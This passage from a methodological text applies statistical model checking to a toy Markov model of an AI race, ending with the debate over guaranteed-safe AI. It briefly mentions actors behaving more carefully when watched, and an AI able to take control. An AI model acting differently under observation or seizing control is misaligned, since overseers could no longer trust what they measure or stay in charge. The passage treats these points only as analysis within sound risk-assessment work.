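Worst-case bounds become wide when there are many inputs. The bowtie model gives 4.3 percent when all 23 inputs are at their most favourable values and 30.1 percent when all are at their least favourable. The stated ranges allow both extremes, but few people would consider them as likely as the middle. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) lists several alternatives for decision processes with uncertain inputs, including methods that minimise regret over a set of possible values and Bayesian methods that look for the values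 at which a property holds.

For a threshold test, it is often more useful to calculate how far an input would have to move to change the result. In the four-state model, the quarterly risk in Racing would have to rise from 0.006 to 0.0086, or by 44 percent. The risk in Regulated would have to rise from 0.002 to about 0.0055, almost three times its value. Calculating these breakeven points requires no distributions, and people who disagree about the inputs can still agree on the breakeven points. But each holds only if the other input stays fixed. If both risks rise together, a 35 percent increase in each is enough to change the result.

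Sobol' indices measure how much of the variance in a model's output comes from each input. Suppose the Racing risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.010 and, independently, the Regulated risk anywhere from 0 to 0.004. The Racing risk then accounts for 88 percent of the variance of p and the Regulated risk for 12 percent, so better evidence about the Racing risk would narrow the distribution of p far more than better evidence about the Regulated risk.

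Estimating these indices for a random model again requires two loops, and too few inner runs make the inputs look more influential than they are. When only the Racing risk is uncertain and each world gets 125 runs, sampling noise roughly doubles the apparent variance of p. The user can estimate this noise and subtract it. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) derives the best division of runs between the loops, which depends on the index being estimated, so a small trial simulation is a sensible start.

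An input's sensitivity index also depends on the range the modeller chose for it. In the bowtie preprint, the threats appear to matter most partly because the analysis varies six of them at once, while it tests access controls, which rank last, as a single barrier on a single path. An input with an overconfidently narrow range will look unimportant in any such ranking, even though it may be the one that most needs research.

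## Comparing policies and allowing for strategic choices

Someone who uses a model of AI development to choose a policy needs to know how much the policy changes p. Suppose that in the four-state model a policy doubles the quarterly chance of moving from Racing to Regulated, from 0.05 to 0.10, so the chance of staying in Racing falls to 0.85. Over 40 quarters, histories then spend 6.657 quarters in Racing and 10.513 in Regulated on average, and

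p = 0.006 × 6.657 + 0.002 × 10.513 = 0.0610.

The policy lowers p from 7.39 to 6.10 percent. To detect this difference by simulation, the standard formula for the number of runs per policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 is for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (the test's power). This requires about 5,900 independent runs for each policy, or 11,800 in total. Estimating the first p to within one percentage point required only 2,630 runs. The comparison needs more because the difference is just 1.3 points and both estimates contribute sampling error.

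### Common random numbers

We can often reduce this number by simulating both policies with the same random draws, a technique known as common random numbers. Let A be 1 if the run without the policy ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and let B be the same for the run with the policy. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the formula that explains the gain:

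variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

Independent runs have a covariance of zero. If the same draws tend to produce catastrophe under both policies, the covariance is positive, so the difference varies less.

The size of the gain depends on how the program turns draws into moves. In the first section, a draw from 0.006 to 0.056 moved a history from Racing to Regulated, and a draw from 0.056 to 0.100 moved it to Safe. If the policy widens the band for Regulated, a draw of 0.08 sends the history without the policy to Safe and its partner with the policy to Regulated, where catastrophe is still possible. Putting the band for Safe before the band for Regulated avoids this, because the policy then leaves the band for Safe where it was.

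| Method | Runs per policy for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 5,900 |
| Same draws, Regulated band first | 1,500 |
| Same draws, Safe band first | 600 |

With the Safe band first, the policy never turns a safe history into a catastrophic one. In 1,000 pairs we would expect 61 in which both runs end in catastrophe, 13 in which only the run without the policy does, and none in which only the run with the policy does. With the Regulated band first, we would expect about 23 pairs with catastrophe only without the policy and 10 with catastrophe only with it. Both orders estimate the same difference, 13 in 1,000, but putting the Regulated band first makes the estimate noisier. The analysis also has to account for the pairing, because a formula for independent runs would give an interval as wide as if the draws had been independent.

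Pairing fails when the same event gets different draws in the two runs. An ordinary generator produces numbers in sequence, so a single extra draw in one run shifts every later number. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a placebo vaccine in a simulated epidemic. The placebo protects nobody, but the program makes a draw to check whether it worked, so every later infection and recovery gets a different number. The four-state model has a similar problem if all runs share one long sequence. Once a history ends earlier under one policy, the two runs in each later pair start at different points in the sequence and become practically independent. Giving each pair its own seed fixes this.

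A separate seed is not enough for a model with several laboratories, because one extra event at one laboratory can shift the random draws for the others. Buffalo and colleagues propose computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "laboratory 3, safety test, quarter 12". The modeller then has to decide which events count as the same under different policies. If a policy delays a laboratory's third training run by two quarters, the modeller could tie the accident draw to the third training run or to the calendar quarter.

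Misaligned draws can make the covariance negative, so that pairing increases the variance. The possible harm in the four-state model is small, because even if the two runs of a pair never both ended in catastrophe, we would need about 6,300 pairs instead of 5,900. For a yes-or-no outcome, we can measure the gain or loss from pairing by counting how often each policy ends in catastrophe and how often both do in the same pair. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) repeats textbook advice that the only way to measure it is to repeat the simulation without common random numbers, but that is unnecessary here.

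*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) measures how much properly aligned random draws improve on a shared seed in health models. For a programme to prevent deaths in childbirth, alignment cut the number of simulations needed by a factor of 38 when the programme reached 10 percent of mothers, but only by a factor of 3 when it reached 90 percent. For estimating infections averted in a model of HIV prevention, the reduction was 24-fold after five years but 1.4-fold after fifty, because by then the intervention had affected most people in the simulation. A policy that changes an AI race early could similarly affect almost everything that follows, so alignment of the draws may help little over a long horizon.

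### Testing many policies

Now suppose a government tests 20 policies against the ten percent threshold, and p is exactly 10 percent under every one. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false pass and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests, as described earlier for several intervals. Each policy then has to pass at the 0.25 percent level, which keeps the chance of any false pass to at most 5 percent even if the tests are not independent. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, use the slightly less strict level 1 − (1 − α)^(1/M) for M tests, which is 0.256 percent here. That formula assumes the tests are independent, but common random numbers make them dependent, so Bonferroni is the safer choice for paired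 policies.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never passes fewer policies. It ranks the policies by the strength of their evidence, tests the strongest at 0.05/20, the next at 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. With either method, the correction less than doubles the number of runs. The fixed test with an indifference region from 0.08 to 0.10 needs about 2,200 runs per policy at a false-pass limit of 5 percent and about 4,150 at 0.25 percent.

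Picking the best performer causes a related error. If all 20 policies have a p of 10 percent and each gets 1,000 independent runs, the lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 8.3 percent, which would pass an ordinary 5 percent test if considered on its own. The government could apply the corrections above, or it could use the first runs only to choose a policy and then test that policy once with fresh runs from a new seed. The fresh test needs no correction because its runs weren't used to choose the policy. But if the policy fails and the government moves on to the second best, it is testing several policies again and has to divide the permitted error among them.

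### Choices that have no probability

So far every move in the model has had a probability. But a laboratory may decide whether to take a risk, and there may be no good reason to assign that decision any particular probability. A model that combines such choices with random moves is a Markov decision process if all the choices serve one aim, and a stochastic game if several players choose with different aims. Once a strategy specifies how every choice is made, the model is again an ordinary chain with a single catastrophe probability p. Different strategies can give different values of p, so the model as a whole has a range of catastrophe probabilities.

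Suppose that in every quarter of Racing the laboratories can be careful, with a catastrophe risk of 0.006, or fast, with a risk of 0.010 and the difference taken from the move to Safe. The government can make a standard effort, with a 0.05 chance of moving to Regulated, or a strong effort, with a 0.10 chance. If nobody changes course, the ten-year probabilities are:

| Government | Laboratories careful | Laboratories fast |
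|---|---|---|
| Standard effort | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Strong effort | 6.1% | 8.8% |

Switching between the options from quarter to quarter cannot take p outside the range from 6.1 to 11.3 percent. The claim that p is under ten percent whatever everyone does is therefore false. But the government can keep p under ten percent whatever the laboratories do, because a strong effort limits p to 8.8 percent. Anyone reporting on such a model has to specify which of these claims they tested.

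When a simulator reaches a choice, it has to pick an option, and a common solution is to pick at random. If both sides choose by coin flip every quarter, p is 8.2 percent. More runs would estimate this figure more precisely but would never produce the 11.3 percent. The gap can be much larger. If catastrophe requires a laboratory to take the riskier of two options ten times in a row, coin flips produce this in one run out of 1,024 on average, while a laboratory that always takes the riskier option does it in every run. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem for a computer virus spreading through a network. A model with fixed infection probabilities leaves out the possibility that the virus might choose its route, which could make it almost certain to reach some machines.

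The worst case can also be too pessimistic, since laboratories presumably want to win the race, not to cause a catastrophe. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the tool PRISM-games handles players whose aims differ but are not directly opposed. The tool can look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. There may be several equilibria, as in Fudenberg and Koh's race, so the user chooses a criterion for selecting one, such as the highest total payoff or the smallest difference between payoffs.

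That criterion can change the risk. In one of their examples, three cars meet at an intersection and each decides whether to proceed. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, two cars with compatible routes go and the third waits, so there are no accidents. In the equilibrium with the most equal payoffs, two drivers randomize, and they collide in about 0.2 percent of encounters. If the drivers can follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, they can have equal payoffs and no accidents. A modeller who assumes the equilibrium with the highest total payoff also assumes that the players coordinate on it, which real laboratories may not do.

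### Searching for the worst strategy

If the model is small, exact model checking can find the lowest and highest probabilities of catastrophe that the available choices allow. It works backwards from the last quarter, selecting the option with the highest probability of catastrophe at each choice for the worst case, or the lowest for the best case. In PRISM the two queries are `Pmax=? [ F<=40 "catastrophe" ]` and `Pmin=? [ F<=40 "catastrophe" ]`. Larger models need sampling, and different sampling methods provide different guarantees.

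**Fixing strategies by hand** is the simplest approach. The user writes down a few plausible strategies, simulates each one separately and applies the usual intervals, corrected for the number of strategies. The resulting guarantee covers only those strategies.

**Sampling** covers more strategies. Even with two options per quarter, a laboratory has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, ways to act over ten years of racing. Legay and colleagues give each strategy a number so that the program doesn't have to store the strategy itself. At every choice, the program combines this number with the history so far and uses the result as the seed for picking an option. A strategy therefore always gives the same choice after the same history, while the model's random moves still vary from run to run. The user draws many strategy numbers, simulates each strategy repeatedly and looks for the highest p.

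The number of samples we need to find a bad strategy depends on how common bad strategies are. Suppose the government makes a standard effort and we sample strategies for the laboratories. About one in twelve has a p above 10 percent, so a few dozen samples would probably include one. But a strategy whose p is within a tenth of a percentage point of the worst case has to be fast in each of the first 14 quarters, and fewer than one in 16,000 strategies are.

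Testing more strategies also creates more chances for error. Legay and colleagues note that without a correction, the highest estimate drifts towards 1 as the number of strategies grows, regardless of the true values. With 1,000 strategies and their corrected error level, the Okamoto rule for a half-width of one percentage point requires about 52,900 runs per strategy instead of 18,445, or 53 million in total. D'Argenio and colleagues reduce this total by using some of the runs for rough estimates, then dropping the strategies that look least extreme and giving their runs to the rest. They report that, for a given number of strategies, this reduces the number of runs by a factor of more than N/(2 + log₂N), where N is the number of runs a single estimate needs. For N = 18,445, the factor is over 1,100. The method still gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because the sample may not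 have included a worse strategy.

**Learning a bad strategy** uses trial and error instead of blind sampling. A reinforcement learning program gets a reward when a run ends in catastrophe and gradually favours the choices that lead there. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to games, where the program learns the best strategy against the worst possible opponent without knowing the transition probabilities. The paper proves that the program converges to the right strategy for a broad class of objectives, but the proof doesn't limit the error after any particular amount of training.

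Once training ends, we can fix the learned strategy and estimate its p with fresh runs. If the whole interval lies above 10 percent, it refutes the claim that every strategy is under the threshold, but an interval entirely below 10 percent is evidence about this strategy only. The certificates that Curcio and colleagues issue for their robot controllers have the same limit, since each covers only the controller that passed the test.

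### Bounds that hold for every strategy

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents an algorithm that computes lower and upper bounds on the worst-case probability of catastrophe. The interval between them contains the true worst-case probability with a confidence the user chooses. The user can stop the algorithm at any time and still get a valid interval, though it may be wide. The algorithm also works for games, where it bounds the probability of catastrophe when one player tries to cause it and the other tries to prevent it.

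The algorithm estimates the effects of individual moves instead of whole strategies. For each option in each state, it counts where the simulated moves lead and computes a cautious lower limit on each transition probability. These limits leave some probability unassigned. The algorithm assigns all of it to catastrophe for the upper bound and none of it for the lower bound, then works backwards through the model to compute both bounds.

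In one of their examples, an option leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. After five tries, one has reached the target and four the dead end. With a permitted error probability of 10 percent, each observed share could be too high by up to 0.48, so the probability of reaching the dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the probability of reaching the target is at most 0.68. After 500 tries, the interval for the probability of reaching the target is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An earlier method with a similar guarantee would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update on the same example.

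The algorithm requires a lower bound on the smallest transition probability in the model, because otherwise it could never rule out an undiscovered transition. If that bound is 0.002, as in the four-state model, the simulations must go from Safe back to Safe more than 5,000 times before the algorithm treats Safe as an end state. In the rare variant from the section on rare catastrophes, this would take about 100 million observations. The algorithm is also designed for properties without a deadline, so we would have to add the current quarter to the state to use it for a ten-year horizon.

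Ashok and colleagues tested the program on 16 benchmark problems, with 30 minutes for each. When the program was given only the smallest probability, the interval was narrower than 0.1 for six problems and still ran from 0 to 1 for five. When it was also given the number of different states each option could lead to, the interval was narrower than 0.01 for 15 of the 16. Whoever wrote the simulator could usually supply that number.

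An interval of width 0.1 is of little use for a threshold of ten percent, and narrow intervals require many observations when quarterly risks are small. In the four-state model, the upper bound counts any probability left over in a quarter as catastrophe, and histories spend about 17 quarters in Racing and Regulated. By a rough calculation, bringing the upper bound within one percentage point of the true value would take over 100 million observations of each of these states. The tighter intervals mentioned in the section on testing would reduce this number, but a user who can list the states and probabilities would do better to solve the model exactly.

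For games, the guarantee also requires that the program can choose both players' actions during the simulation, or that the opponent plays fairly. Otherwise, as Ashok and colleagues note, an opponent could avoid its best strategy while the program is collecting data. In a simulated race the modeller controls every laboratory, so this condition is easy to meet. If real laboratories behaved more carefully when watched, data from them would not meet it.

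## What a bound inside the model says about the world

Suppose someone has avoided all the errors described so far, and the test shows that p is under ten percent. Applying this result to the real world takes a short argument:

1. In the model, the probability of catastrophe within ten years is under ten percent.
2. The model describes AI development well enough.
3. So the real probability of catastrophe within ten years is under ten percent.

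Simulation can make the first premise almost certain. With about 5,000 runs, a test can limit the chance of a false pass to one in a million and still pass the four-state model 95 percent of the time. But more runs cannot support the second premise, because every run comes from the model whose accuracy is in doubt.

How good the model has to be depends on the claim it is used to support. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system at the required precision, even if it is wrong in other respects. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is adequate for many purposes but not for calculating electron orbits. A model of AI development could get most dates wrong and still be adequate for testing the probability of catastrophe against a ten percent threshold, as long as those errors hardly affected that probability.

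The first premise is about p, a frequency that anyone can estimate by running the model thousands of times. The conclusion is about the "real probability" of catastrophe, which is a degree of belief based on the evidence, because AI development happens only once. Doubt about the model is also a degree of belief, so the two can be combined.

### Allowing for an unsound model

Let X be the event that catastrophe occurs. Ord and colleagues split its probability according to whether the argument behind an estimate is sound. For a simulated model, this gives

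P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound),

where the vertical bar means "given that the model is". Simulation estimates only P(X | sound). Suppose we give the four-state model a 10 percent chance of being unsound, and put the risk in that case at 40 percent. Then

P(X) = 0.0739 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.0665 + 0.0400 = 0.1065,

or 10.7 percent. The model passes the test, but the overall probability is above the threshold, and more than a third of it comes from the case that nobody simulated. The table shows the result for other assumptions.

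| Chance that the model is unsound | Risk if unsound: 2% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 8.7% | 10.7% |
| 25% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 13.7% | 23.7% |

Doubt about the model can lower the estimate as well as raise it, as the 2 percent column shows. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but they were writing about calculated probabilities so low that practically any other value would be higher. Someone who sets no limit on the risk in the unsound case has to allow for 100 percent. The four-state result then stays under ten percent only if the chance of unsoundness is below 2.8 percent.

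For very low calculated probabilities, the second term can dominate. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the probability of a catastrophe given in a report is one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is, the overall probability is about one in a million. They expect the correction to be unimportant for moderate risks. If the four-state model had a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and the risk were 40 percent in that case, the result would rise only from 7.39 to 7.42 percent. The correction matters more here because we should put the chance that a model of AI development is unsound much higher than one in a thousand.

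The rare variant of the four-state model had a catastrophe probability of 7.39 in a million. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model is unsound, and a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is 4 percent, over 5,000 times as high. Importance sampling can estimate the model's figure very precisely, but this figure hardly affects the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of a mistake in any argument for such a low probability is far larger than the probability itself.

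### Where the extra numbers could come from

One way to estimate the chance of unsoundness is to use the record of past mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do. This is a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Other studies they cite found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and in about 88 percent of audited spreadsheets. Most of these errors probably did not affect the conclusions, and none of the samples consists of models of AI development, so the record gives only a rough starting point.

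Ord and colleagues recommend estimating three parts separately: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculations are correct. In the four-state model, the theory includes the assumption that the next move depends only on the present state. The model is the choice of states and moves, and the calculation is the code. With probabilities of 97, 94 and 99 percent, the chance that all three hold is

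0.97 × 0.94 × 0.99 = 0.903,

which leaves a chance of unsoundness of about 10 percent. These three numbers are only an illustration, and 94 percent is generous for a model with four states. The split is still useful because each part has its own remedy. A programmer can find most coding errors by comparing simulated results with the exact answer for a small version, but that comparison cannot reveal a missing state.

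A modeller can also estimate the chance of error for each step of simulated time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a model goes wrong with probability at most ε per step, it stays right for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 40 quarters, this lower bound is 66.9 percent if ε is one in 100 per quarter, and 96.1 percent if ε is one in 1,000. If we count every such failure as a catastrophe, even the smaller error rate raises the four-state result to 11.3 percent. To keep the result under ten percent, ε would have to be below about one in 1,500 per quarter.

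The risk in the unsound case is harder to estimate, because the model can't be used to estimate it. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues wrote that few people would dispute that we have very little idea of this value. For AI, estimates can come from other models, surveys and broad comparisons with earlier technologies. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's model that lets users weight its step-by-step calculation against such "outside view" arguments. A weighted average that gives the calculation three times the weight of the outside view has the same form as assuming a 25 percent chance of unsoundness. With these weights, the four-state result and an outside estimate of 20 percent average to 10.5 percent.

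These methods show which disagreements matter, though a sceptic could reject any number they produce. For example, if two people agree that the risk in the unsound case is 40 percent, the claim about the world depends on whether the chance of unsoundness is above or below 8 percent.

### "Three in a million"

A famous probability from the Manhattan Project shows how people can repeat a number that has no calculation behind it. Some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She wrote that Compton had decided to stop if the chance of destroying the Earth proved to be more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less.

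Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, looked for the source of the figure in the physicists' analysis. The physicists argued that the reaction could not sustain itself, but they gave no estimate of the risk and no result from which to derive one. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for, and called for more work. Kent also asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

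The quotation itself is uncertain. Compton never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that he probably did say it. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* casts doubt on the interview because many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. An addendum to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

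The economist Mattias Polborn makes a more general criticism in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). Polborn calls such an exact bound "pure fantasy", because any simulation of a nuclear explosion either ignites the atmosphere or doesn't. The uncertainty is about whether the physicists had the right model. Polborn suggests a realistic estimate might have been 1 percent, but gives no calculation for that number either. Bethe told readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probabilities. In the decomposition, Bethe's claim makes P(X | sound) zero, so any remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument was wrong.

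Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but the same laboratory later used the wrong model for a bomb test. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. As Ord and colleagues explain, the designers understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. More precise calculations with the same model would not have corrected that omission.

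The four-state model is random, so its 7.39 percent is a result of the model rather than an invented figure. Polborn's criticism still applies to drawing conclusions about the real world from that result.

### Checking a model of something that happens once

Modellers can't compare p with a real frequency of catastrophes, but they can test the model's predictions about intermediate events, such as how long a race lasts. In the four-state model, for example, a race has a 12 percent probability of lasting at least 20 quarters. A real race that lasted that long would be mild evidence against the model. A race would have to last 29 quarters, or more than seven years, before the predicted probability fell below 5 percent.

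Even a successful prediction may be irrelevant to the risk. Raising the quarterly risk in Racing to 0.009, as in the first section, pushes p above ten percent but doesn't change how long races last or how often they lead to regulation. We therefore can't tell which version is right by observing how long a race lasts or whether regulation follows.

Ord and colleagues suggest testing predictions about smaller and more frequent disasters, which is more informative. Suppose the model also predicted ten serious incidents for every catastrophe that comes directly from Racing, or a 6 percent chance of an incident each quarter. The probability of incidents in five or more of 20 quarters would be about 0.6 percent, so observing that many would be a strong reason to revise the model. Observing a normal number would be weaker evidence for the model, because the ratio of ten to one might itself be wrong.

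Comparing a model with past trends is easier, but a model whose inputs were chosen to match those trends will match them. It is fairer to fit the model to data up to some date and check its predictions for later years. Assumptions about the speed of AI progress can fail this test quickly. In early 2024, ARIA, a British government research agency, published its plan for a programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI. By late 2025 it had stopped the machine learning part because the programme director, based on the trend over the last four or five frontier models, now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). A simulation of AI development that used the 2024 expectations would have needed the same correction.

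A model that has matched the past may also stop doing so. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations and advise assuming that conditions will change. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low, because observers would find their own planet intact even in a universe where most planets are destroyed. Physicists had relied on the long survival of the Earth and other bodies in a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. Ord and colleagues recount that Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out this flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis still gave a very low risk, but nobody had known that when the experiments began.

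A second model that gives the same result can lower the overall probability, especially if its failures are independent of the first's. Suppose two teams both get 7.39 percent, and each model has an independent 10 percent chance of being unsound. The chance that both are unsound is then 1 percent. If the risk in that case is 40 percent, the overall probability falls from 10.7 percent with one model to 7.7 percent with two. If half of each model's chance of failure comes from a shared assumption, the chance that both are unsound is about 5.3 percent and the overall probability is 9.1 percent. Gan's three papers share a hazard equation, so agreement among them would add little.

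The safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider was better structured. It argued that black holes would decay, that any that did not decay would keep their charge, and that stable, neutral ones would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers the case where the one before it fails. Ord and colleagues praised this structure, though they wanted further work before the collider started. They also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, because modellers who expect a particular answer tend to find it.

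### The dispute over quantitative guarantees

People disagree about whether such numbers are worth having. Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want AI systems to come with a quantitative bound on harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification. Their proposal concerns particular AI systems, whereas the models in the earlier sections cover a whole race between laboratories. But both depend on a world model, so the same objections apply.

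One argument for a bound is that the alternatives cover too little. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for the ARIA programme, objects that an ordinary evaluation tries a finite set of questions and gives little confidence about the rest. A probabilistic guarantee, by contrast, could cover an infinite range of starting conditions. Teams of people must audit the world model before anyone relies on it, so it has to be readable. The four-state model at least meets this requirement. Its table shows the assumption that regulation never collapses, while someone who simply estimates the risk at 7 percent may have made the same assumption without mentioning it.

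*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes one critic, Andrew Dickson, who argues that guarantees will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, not to the world itself. His example is the Perseverance lander, where engineers had a guarantee about the onboard software but none about the landing on Mars. He thinks it would be more reasonable to use formal models for very rough estimates of failure rates.

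The response is that, although guarantees are about models, a model can be true without being exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. A monitor can also compare the model with incoming data and switch to a more cautious system when they don't match. This works well for a machine that has a safe fallback. For AI development as a whole, a range wide enough to be true may be too wide to support the claim. The ranges for the two quarterly risks in the section on uncertain inputs gave a p between 4.7 and 10.8 percent, which doesn't establish that p is under 10 percent.

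Ranges also don't account for a transition that nobody has thought of. A modeller can add a catch-all transition to catastrophe, as in the calculation with ε, but has no data to estimate its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step of a pathway does not necessarily support the whole pathway. For instance, evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not show whether people would recover.

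Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions that could be wrong, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to take control would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. The first reply seems right, but it is a better reason to build the model than to trust its percentage. The second shows at most that a very capable system could have an accurate model, not that people have one now. It also doesn't apply to catastrophes that result from competition or accident without any planning.

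The charge of false precision is partly about presentation, since writing "7.39 percent" suggests an accuracy that the table of unsound cases rules out. The deeper disagreement is over whether any number is meaningful when experts differ so much. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which supports model-based risk analysis, acknowledges that one expert may say 15 percent where another says 80, and that a decision based on the average would be hard to defend.

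They still prefer a model because people can argue about its parts. Their main example is a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off California. After decades of deadlock, a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, and 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan. This is evidence that models help people agree, though not that the forecasts were accurate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. For example, the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on.

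Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods cannot give provable guarantees for systems that rely on machine learning in open environments, such as self-driving cars. They propose weaker, statistical guarantees, supported by a detailed simulation of the system and its surroundings. These guarantees also depend on the second premise, that the simulation is accurate enough.

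ARIA's programme now concentrates on systems that engineers can test more directly. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, begins with cybersecurity and also lists applications such as balancing electricity grids. She still wants bounds on the probability of harm, and notes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. A grid operator can compare a model with reality every day, but researchers have far fewer chances to do this for AI development as a whole, so the critics' objections are stronger there.

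### What a report of the result must state

A reader can judge a claim of "under ten percent" only if the report gives the information behind it. For 1,000 runs of the four-state model, it would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Entering the state Catastrophe; threshold of 10 percent, chosen before the runs |
| Start and horizon | Racing; 40 quarters |
| Runs | 1,000 runs, 74 catastrophes, no runs discarded; seed and program version recorded |
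| Method | Number of runs fixed in advance; one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound of 8.9 percent at 95 percent confidence |
| Inputs | Invented quarterly probabilities; p reaches 10 percent if the risk in Racing rises from 0.006 to 0.0086 |
| Strategies | None; if laboratories can choose to go faster, p can reach 11.3 percent |
| Known omissions | Regulation cannot collapse, and Safe is permanent |

Leaving out the time horizon can make a claim badly wrong. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of a catastrophe over the Brookhaven collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent points out that the bound allows a high probability of destroying the Earth within that time. If the risk equalled the bound in every decade, the total risk would be 63 percent.

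The version of a paper matters because authors sometimes withdraw a claim. A second group first described its bounds as leaving a comfortable margin, then removed that claim after Kent's criticism. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original paper. Kent also recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk well before an experiment and involving experts who have no stake in it. Both steps would also be sensible for a laboratory that simulates the consequences of its own plans.

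If the report also makes a claim about the real world, it has to state the assumed chance that the model is unsound and the assumed risk in that case. With a simulated bound of 8.9 percent and a 40 percent risk if the model is unsound, the total risk stays below 10 percent only if the chance of unsoundness is below about 3.5 percent. More runs would lower the bound and raise that limit, but not above 8 percent, because p itself is 7.39 percent.
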